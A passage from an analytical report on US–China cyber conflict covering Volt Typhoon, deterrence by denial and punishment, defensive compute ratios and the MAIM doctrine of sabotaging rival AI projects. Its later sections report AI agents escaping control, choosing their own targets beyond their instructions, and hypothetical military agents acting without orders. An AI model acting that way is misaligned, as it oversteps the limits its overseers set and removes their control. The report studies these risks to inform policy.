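China also controls information about software flaws. A 2021 regulation requires makers of software and network equipment to report a new flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The Record's *Three hacking groups, two vulnerabilities and all eyes on China* quotes an analyst who knows of no other country that legally requires people to tell the state about a flaw before they tell the product's maker. In late 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after an engineer there found a severe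 flaw in a widely used program and reported it to the program's developers first.

Early reports of software flaws could help the Chinese government warn Chinese organizations, but they could also give its hackers flaws to exploit. In July 2025, three groups based in China began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software a day before Microsoft released a fix, and attackers breached at least 400 organizations. Investigators suspected a leak from Chinese companies that receive Microsoft's advance warnings. Some of these companies also work with a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security. If the suspicion is right, the reporting system helped China's attackers more than its defenders. Nobody has publicly confirmed a leak, but Microsoft has since restricted several Chinese organizations' access to the warnings.

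The government is also replacing foreign software. A 2022 directive reportedly told state-owned companies to replace it in their office and business systems by 2027. This reduces the risk that an American supplier will help the NSA or obey an order to cut China off, as Anthropic obeyed an order to cut off its foreign customers in June 2026. The time center's attackers got in through foreign phones, so Beijing has a reason for the policy beyond helping its own industry.

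### The claim that openness is a weakness

Jack Goldsmith and Stuart Russell argued in *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (2018) that the qualities Americans most admire in their society put it at a disadvantage against authoritarian states online. Goldsmith is a Harvard law professor. Russell was a British official on loan to Harvard, not the AI researcher of the same name. Their claim covers what they call "soft" operations, such as espionage, propaganda, the publication of stolen documents and fairly minor disruption, but not destructive attacks.

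They discuss six American strengths that become weaknesses. American companies own more secrets worth stealing than their foreign rivals do. Daily life in the country depends more on networks, so an attacker has more targets. A free press spreads stolen documents, as American media did with Democratic Party emails in 2016. The government admits its losses, and when it then fails to respond, it shows that its defenses are poor. The law keeps officials out of private networks, and a dislike of regulation leaves companies free to neglect their security.

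Some of these disadvantages are hard to remove because the United States can't retaliate in the same way. If it stole a Chinese company's trade secret, it would have no fair way to choose which American company should get the secret. Its dependence on networks also makes retaliation risky. In 2012, the White House dropped a plan to strike back at Iranian hackers who had disrupted American banks' websites, after the Treasury secretary warned that the banks could not withstand another round of attacks.

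Salt Typhoon fits this argument well because the networks were privately owned and weakly regulated, and the government could neither repair them nor keep the failure quiet. But one of the six points has weakened since 2018. Goldsmith and Russell contrasted the United States with North Korea, where there is little to attack. Much of daily life in China now depends on phones, so China has a very large attack surface too.

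The essay also can't establish which country loses more, and it doesn't try to. It assumes that other countries suffer comparable intrusions but don't announce them, so a comparison of published losses would make the United States look worse even if China had lost just as much.

### How controlled systems fail

Some Chinese data leaks have been too large to hide. In 2022, someone offered to sell records on about a billion people, apparently taken from the Shanghai police. Reporters called some of the people listed and confirmed their details. The database had reportedly been open to the internet for more than a year. Censors removed discussion of the leak from Chinese social media. In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of internal files leaked even from a company and a research laboratory that help build the Great Firewall.

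A government that collects everyone's data in one place gives thieves a better target. Similarly, when many sites depend on one shared system, a single fault or attack can stop them all. Iran's filling stations depended on a national payment system, and in December 2023 hackers disabled about 70% of them at once. In August 2025, the Great Firewall blocked most encrypted web traffic between China and the rest of the world for 74 minutes, and nobody has explained why.

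Open markets produce uniform systems too. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. China largely escaped because few of its companies used the product. Replacing foreign software therefore protected China from this failure, but a country that moves everyone to one domestic product exposes them all to that product's failures.

Russia's controls have not kept out determined attackers either. In July 2025, hackers opposed to the war in Ukraine forced Aeroflot, the national airline, to cancel dozens of flights. They claimed to have been inside its network for a year.

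Secrecy makes such failures harder to learn from. Other Chinese institutes that used the same phones could not read about the attack on the time center until October 2025, though the ministry may have warned them privately. CISA made a similar mistake by withholding its 2022 report, but in the United States a lawsuit and pressure from a senator eventually led to its release.

On this evidence, central control probably helps a government act quickly once someone has found an intruder but does little to help find one. Goldsmith and Russell are right that open societies have trouble forcing companies to repair their networks, but the evidence that these societies lose more overall is weak.

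### Defensive compute that does not reach the target

Salt Typhoon's victims were large companies in the country with 72% of the world's AI compute. Many other organizations are in a worse position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, are slow to update it and employ few security staff. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Many British businesses are tiny, so these figures probably overstate the neglect among organizations that matter to a hostile state.

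Such neglect has often been a reasonable risk, because skilled attackers were scarce and most companies were not worth their time. Murphy and Stone predicted that AI would end this protection by making each attack cheaper. The ARTEX campaigns, in which small teams could target hundreds of organizations at once, support the prediction.

AI also helps defenders, but much of the help comes in a form these organizations can't easily use. They can usually get the repairs they need. Equifax, an American credit bureau, received a warning about a severe flaw in March 2017 and repaired most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application two months later, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million people.

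An AI system that kept an inventory of Equifax's machines might have found the forgotten application. But an audit had recommended an automated inventory years earlier, and the company had not built one. Every organization's network is different, so somebody has to connect the AI to it, give it access and act on what it finds. Trailing-edge organizations lack people to do this. They still benefit when Microsoft or Google uses AI to improve products they already have, provided they install the updates.

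Murphy and Stone also draw on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which suggests that the exchange ratio *k* is worse for neglected systems. When both sides invest little, extra effort tends to favor the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both invest a lot, it tends to favor the defender, because a fixed system has a limited number of flaws and the defender can eventually find nearly all of them. Defenders of real systems never quite reach that point, because the systems keep changing.

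Money could be a problem for better-run organizations too. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the most capable AI across their whole attack surface, while an attacker can aim it at one part.

### Taiwan's 2.63 million attempts a day

Lee, who wrote *Dark models*, visited Taiwan in July 2026. In almost every meeting, people mentioned, without alarm, the National Security Bureau's 2024 figure of 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day. Lee saw no sign of a rapid government response.

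The 2024 figure and the 2.63 million for 2025 do not show a reliable trend, because the first covers the government's own network and the second covers critical infrastructure, including hospitals and banks. Neither figure measures damage. Security systems may record every automated probe as an attempt, so one scanner that tests a thousand machines can add a thousand to the count. One program like QScan, pointed at Taiwan, could produce most of the daily total without breaking into any system. The AI agents that entered Taiwanese government networks in July 2026 would barely have changed the count.

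Taiwan would not need many chips to examine all these attempts. If a model read 5,000 tokens about each one, it would read

2.63 million × 5,000 / 86,400 ≈ 152,000 tokens per second

If an H100 reads 5,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier estimates, this would take about 30 chips. It is harder to get the records from hundreds of separate organizations and have someone at each one respond.

### Correcting the ratio

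Of the terms in *R*, this problem changes *d*, because only compute that reaches the exposed systems should count. If *r* is the fraction of defensive compute that does so, the ratio becomes

R = (r × d × c) / (a × s)

With the United States and China each using 1% of their compute, *R* was 7.2. If China attacks only trailing-edge organizations and 5% of American defensive compute reaches them, *R* falls to 0.36. The United States would need *r*, the share that reaches them, to be about 14% just to match the attacker's compute. Nobody has measured *r*, and 5% is only an illustration.

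At an *r* of 5%, defenders still have 12 times as much compute as a small campaign like Vapor Panda's, even using the high estimate of 600 chips. But 5% is an average, and *r* may have been close to zero at the nine organizations the group is known to have entered.

China could probably raise its own *r* by decree, at least in government offices and state-owned companies, but that would not make up for its shortage of chips. Even if all its defensive compute reached the right systems, its *R* against an equal American effort would stay at 0.14. The United States has the chips but a low *r*. Raising *r* from 5% to 15% would triple its *R*. To do the same with *r* at 5%, it would have to add about 288,000 H100-equivalents to the 144,000 already used for defense.

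## Whether defense against a state is just deterrence: the Volt Typhoon case

Better defenses on exposed networks would stop more intrusions but would not stop a government from ordering new ones. No defender can close China's data centers, or arrest its hackers while they stay in China. The Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon is a good test of whether defense against a state is therefore only deterrence, which means persuading the other government that an attack is not worth making. It is a good test because US agencies believe the group entered American infrastructure to prepare for a conflict rather than to steal secrets.

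### Footholds in water and power systems

Microsoft and the security agencies of five allied countries exposed Volt Typhoon on May 24, 2023. Microsoft believed, with only medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

In *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, from February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI said they now had high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. They had confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transportation and water organizations on the US mainland and in territories including Guam, which has major American military bases.

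The agencies inferred this purpose from the group's behavior. Once inside, the hackers studied the network and then did little except return over several years to collect current passwords. In one confirmed case, they reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. Some victims were small organizations that served larger ones or important places. The inference is reasonable because a local water utility has few secrets that would justify years of spying, but nobody has published an order or plan that confirms it.

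The agencies also found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The first intrusions therefore happened by early 2019, two years before the mid-2021 start date that Bamber and Shelley give. Volt Typhoon did this without AI agents, mostly by using real accounts and the administration tools already on its victims' computers, which left little for security software to detect.

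### What the cleanups achieved

The group concealed its origin by sending its traffic through other people's routers, mostly old models that no longer received security updates. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes how the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the group's malware from hundreds of American routers in December 2023. The FBI also blocked the routers from reconnecting to the hackers, but restarting a router removed that protection.

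Volt Typhoon had already begun to replace the network. *Silent Train* (2026), from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, dates the first consistent activity on the replacement to November 2023, shortly before the cleanup, and reports that this activity increased after a second disruption of the old network. Lumen is one of the telecom companies that Salt Typhoon breached.

The new arrangement is much harder to attack. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers can link a fresh chain of hijacked devices in less than two minutes. They use it for about four hours on average, then clean up and abandon it. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said "there isn't one network to take down." Over three years, his team notified hundreds of victims, most often in Hawaii, California and Texas, and helped uncover at least four previously unknown software flaws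 the group was using. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

Officials and private investigators disagree about how much access Volt Typhoon still has. In July 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA said the group had been "not successful" at staying in critical infrastructure, according to HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. About seven months later, Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said the group was still getting into utilities and there were compromised sites "we will never find." The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Lee thinks several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the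 intruders, but that many water utilities never will.

Both had an interest in their claims, since Walter was describing her own government's success and Lee sells help to utilities. Lumen's findings support Lee's claim that the group kept attacking, but they don't show how many old footholds remain. In April 2026, CISA and partners in Britain, Germany, Japan and other countries were still warning about Volt Typhoon by name, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

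### A denial and a reported admission

China denies any involvement. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* notes that American officials were used to hearing their Chinese counterparts blame a criminal group. But at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, according to Paganini's *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (2025), Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's Foreign Ministry, linked the intrusions to American military support for Taiwan.

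The account comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper described the Chinese officials' remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*), but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

If the delegation was right, Volt Typhoon is itself a tool for deterring the United States. China would be threatening to disrupt American water, power and ports if Washington came to Taiwan's defense. The threat works only if Americans believe that China has this access. A missile still works after the enemy has photographed it, but any proof of access detailed enough to convince Americans would also help them find and remove it. This may be why an ambiguous remark in a private meeting is the closest that China is reported to have come to making the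 threat.

### Denial and punishment

Governments can deter an attack in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens a costly response afterward. In a simple model, an attack is worth attempting if

p × B > c + q × L

Here *p* is the chance of success, *B* is what success is worth to the attacker, *c* is the cost of the attempt, *q* is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and *L* is the harm the punishment does. Denial lowers *p* or *B*, or raises *c*. Punishment raises *q* or *L*.

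Suppose a foothold in a utility is worth $1 million to a state, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each attempt costs $1,000. An attempt is then worth $100,000 on average, before subtracting its cost. If the chance of punishment is 1%, the punishment has to cost the state at least $9.9 million to deter an attempt. Without any punishment, defenders would have to reduce the success rate to one in a thousand to remove the expected gain.

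If defenders reduced the chance of success only to one in 200, each $1,000 attempt would still bring in $5,000 on average, so the attacker would keep trying even though defenders had prevented 95% of the break-ins. Defense can therefore work very well without deterring anyone, and this will happen more often as attempts become cheaper.

Defenders can also reduce *B* by making a successful intrusion less useful, for instance by preparing to restore service quickly. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity* (2024), a fact sheet about Volt Typhoon for the heads of infrastructure companies, advises them to test whether they can run their equipment manually. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, the utilities' staff restored it within hours by operating switches by hand.

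### Spying, sabotage and crime

Governments seldom punish ordinary espionage severely, because nearly all of them do it and heavy penalties would expose their own spies to the same treatment. In 2015, after hackers believed to be Chinese took the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that one had to "kind of salute" them and that the United States would have done the same. Donald Trump made a similar point before meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026: "We spy on China; they spy on us."

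The theft of trade secrets is a partial exception, since Washington says it does not steal them to help American companies. In September 2015, under threat of US sanctions, Xi promised that China would not steal them for its companies either. The security company FireEye later found that Chinese intrusions had declined, but the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before he made the promise. American officials eventually accused China of breaking the promise. The threat of sanctions may have helped for a while, but this is weak evidence that it did.

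The threat of punishment is more believable for sabotage, because the damage is visible and the victim may treat it as an act of war. NATO has held since 2014 that a serious cyberattack could trigger its mutual defense clause. No great power is publicly known to have used a cyberattack to cause major physical damage in another great power. The best-known destructive attacks hit weaker countries. They include Stuxnet, which targeted Iran's nuclear program and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, and Russia's attacks on Ukraine.

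Volt Typhoon has caused no publicly known outage. Beijing may be deterred by fear of the American response, or it may be saving its access for a war, since attacking a power grid in peacetime would gain little and would use up access that took years to build. An outside observer would see the same restraint in either case.

Criminals want money, so police can deter them with arrests and seizures, and victims can deter them by refusing to pay. The threat of arrest has little effect when a state shelters the criminals. Deterrence by punishment then requires threatening the government that protects them, which can deny knowing about the crime.

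### The theory of constant contact

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that deterrence is the wrong model for most of what happens in cyberspace. Nuclear deterrence works if nobody uses the weapons. But networks connect every state to its rivals all the time, and each state can gain by exploiting the others' weaknesses without threatening anyone. They therefore think security comes from persistence. A state has to keep finding weaknesses in its own networks and its opponents' before the opponents do, and keep interrupting the opponents' operations. They accept that deterrence may still prevent attacks as destructive as an armed assault.

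This is close to official American practice. In 2018, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted a doctrine of "persistent engagement", under which it tries to disrupt hackers at their source. It also sends teams to allied countries to look for intruders in their networks.

The history of Volt Typhoon since 2023 looks much as the theory would predict. The FBI cleaned the routers, the hackers moved to new ones, Lumen followed them and warned their victims, and neither side needed to threaten the other. Deterrence or patience better explains than the theory does why the group has never used its access to cause damage.

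The theory is also hard to test. Its supporters can say that contact is constant if intrusions continue, and that persistence worked if they decline. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, warned in 2019 that nobody knew whether the American doctrine would calm opponents or provoke them. So far the doctrine has not made Volt Typhoon give up, though it may have made the group's work slower and more expensive.

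### Whether one reduces to the other

The case for treating defense as deterrence starts from the fact that a defender can't cut off a state's own compute the way a provider can cut off a customer. Anthropic could end GTG-1002's use of Claude by closing accounts, but only war would take away the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. China could not disarm the United States either, and each government can rebuild what the other disrupts. Neither uses far more of its compute for attack, partly because its own economy needs the chips and partly because it fears the response.

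In the compute ratio, punishment mainly affects *a*, the fraction of its compute that the attacker uses for attack. A threat that kept China from raising that fraction from 1% to 10% would help the United States as much as adding about 1.3 million H100-equivalents of defensive compute, which is more than it could plausibly add.

But the other terms in the ratio do not depend on threats. Automatic lockouts defeated Storm-0940's password guessing. Patching, monitoring and replacing old keys probably determined which of its targets Vapor Panda got into. States tolerate espionage even when they catch it, so these measures are nearly all the protection a ministry or company has against it.

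A victim also cannot threaten punishment effectively if it cannot tell whether its attacker is a Chinese intelligence service or a criminal using the same free program. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not acting for any government, and it is unclear what threat would have influenced them. A government could still threaten the developer that let such agents escape, or a country that refused to switch them off. Such threats might make people more careful beforehand, but they would not stop agents that had already escaped.

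Deterrence and defense therefore each matter most where the other is weak. Defenders have to rely on patching and detection against spying and crime. In a war, American defenders may depend heavily on China's fear of retaliation to prevent attacks on poorly maintained infrastructure, because some utilities will not find the intruders in time.

### Faster attacks and accidental escalation

AI lowers *c*, the cost of an attempt, so attackers can keep trying at success rates that would once have discouraged them. It also makes each attempt faster. Microsoft has warned that ARTEX can get from first reconnaissance to lasting, privileged access in minutes, depending on how well the target is defended. Speed makes denial harder but has little effect on punishment, because a government can retaliate weeks later.

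Attribution is a bigger problem for punishment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, and that a state which expects to stay anonymous will be more willing to attack. Hackers who run a domestic or downloaded model leave no record with an American provider. In the example above, if the chance of punishment fell from 1% to 0.1%, the penalty would have to rise from $9.9 million to $99 million to have the same effect. Agents can also help investigators by leaving transcripts, such as those CrowdStrike recovered of Vapor Panda's work, but a careful state would leave fewer transcripts.

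Today's agents seem poorly suited to operations like Volt Typhoon's. The group works very hard to stay unnoticed, and ARTEX is conspicuous. An agent that could wait quietly inside a network and act without instructions would be more useful for wartime sabotage, because the attacker might lose its connection to the target during a war.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argue that military AI cyber agents are technically feasible, that rivalry between states will push militaries to build them, and that they could cause a catastrophe. As remedies, they propose political agreements, defensive AI, and non-digital backups for essential services.

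A military AI agent might spread as widely as the NotPetya malware and act as unpredictably as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. NotPetya, which was Russian, spread from Ukraine in 2017 to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and caused about $10 billion in damage while following fixed instructions. OpenAI's agents chose their own methods and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

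The targeted government would have trouble interpreting such an attack. If a Chinese agent shut down an American port without an order from Beijing, Washington would see Chinese tools and a familiar target, and might reasonably think a war over Taiwan had begun. Beijing's denial would sound like all its earlier ones. If both countries had also let AI systems respond automatically, the exchange could escalate before anyone in either government understood how it had started.

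No military is publicly known to have deployed an agent like this, so the risk remains a forecast. Requiring a person to approve any disruptive action would reduce the risk. But that safeguard fails when the agent has lost contact with its own forces, which is exactly when a military would most want an autonomous agent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies deterrence to AI development itself. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state tries to gain lasting dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it can succeed or lose control of the AI, since either outcome would threaten them. If every state knows this, none should make the attempt. Hendrycks,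 Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The authors describe a ladder of possible responses:

1. Spying on a developer's staff, messages and facilities.
2. Secretly degrading the training of a model, or stealing its weights.
3. Openly attacking data centers or their power plants with cyber weapons.
4. Attacking these sites physically.
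5. Widening the conflict or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default, because sabotage is much easier than protection. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build data centers far from cities, stop chip smuggling and accept inspections. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

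MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name implies. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at RAND, pointed out that mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for an attack, while MAIM threatens to attack first. It is mostly deterrence by denial, since sabotage would take away what a country hoped to gain. A country whose data centers had just exploded might respond as it would to any other act of war. MAIM's proponents reply that rivals would be tempted to strike anyway, and that it is safer if everyone knows in advance what would provoke them.

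The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raises a different problem, that a state must see what its rivals are building. Satellites can find a large data center but not a better algorithm inside it, so a state might miss a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies would require only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. The security reviews that reportedly found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers support this reply. But a state with that much access might prefer to steal the model and catch up.

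Secret sabotage also fits poorly with deterrence. The paper notes that training runs are unpredictable enough for sabotage to pass as an ordinary fault. A developer that blames a faulty chip will repair it and start again. The sabotage delays the developer, but it can deter only if the victim knows, or at least suspects, what happened. Open attacks would be a clearer warning but would carry a much higher risk of war.

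The two countries' threats are less symmetrical than the name suggests, because the United States has several times as much AI compute as China, spread over many sites. China would have to disable far more compute than the United States would to set the other's developers back by the same amount. China's threat would be strongest against a single project that depended on one enormous site, and weaker against several companies that could each continue if another failed.

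### Washington's response

In July 2026, more than 20 security leaders from industry, government and civil society rated a national AI deterrence strategy the most important of the possible projects they considered. The strategy would use a different kind of deterrence, setting clear policies to discourage foreign states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI systems. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) gathered these views through interviews and a workshop for *AI Security Priorities*. When the participants ranked the projects by value for money, a free collection of security tools and guidance came first, and deterrence was not among the top six.

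This proposal conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want every great power's most dangerous AI projects to remain open to sabotage, and they recommend formal understandings against fortifying data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. Gekker and colleagues want to protect American AI systems from sabotage. If the United States succeeded, China would lose much of its ability to stop an American bid for dominance. A government could try to combine the two approaches by protecting ordinary AI services and accepting inspections of its most advanced projects, but it would have to trust its rivals to distinguish the services from the projects.

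Official US policy emphasizes punishment. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 lists shaping adversaries' behavior as the first of its six pillars, and in August the administration decided to recruit private hackers against criminals. The administration has been milder toward China. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Washington had dropped a plan to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to preserve a trade truce. A rival that sees this will probably lower its estimate of *q*. Meanwhile, CISA, which helps with denial, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

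The suspected Chinese breaches of systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department have so far followed the usual pattern for espionage. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) reports that officials had grown more confident of a Chinese connection, but by the evening of December 4 none of the agencies had publicly said who was responsible. In a November 30 alert, CISA had acknowledged numerous incidents involving tools like ARTEX but named no country. The Chinese embassy has since accused unnamed parties of spreading disinformation to smear China, and called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity.

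The only specific demands that IANS reports from Washington concern defense. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee told Trump to protect government networks, rebuild CISA and extend a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats. The news was a day old, and governments often take months to announce sanctions or charges, so the lack of a public punishment means little yet. Trump had said of other recent disruptions in November, "It's life." If that remains his view, China will have little reason to expect a penalty for the next intrusion, and the United States will have to rely on making it harder to carry out.
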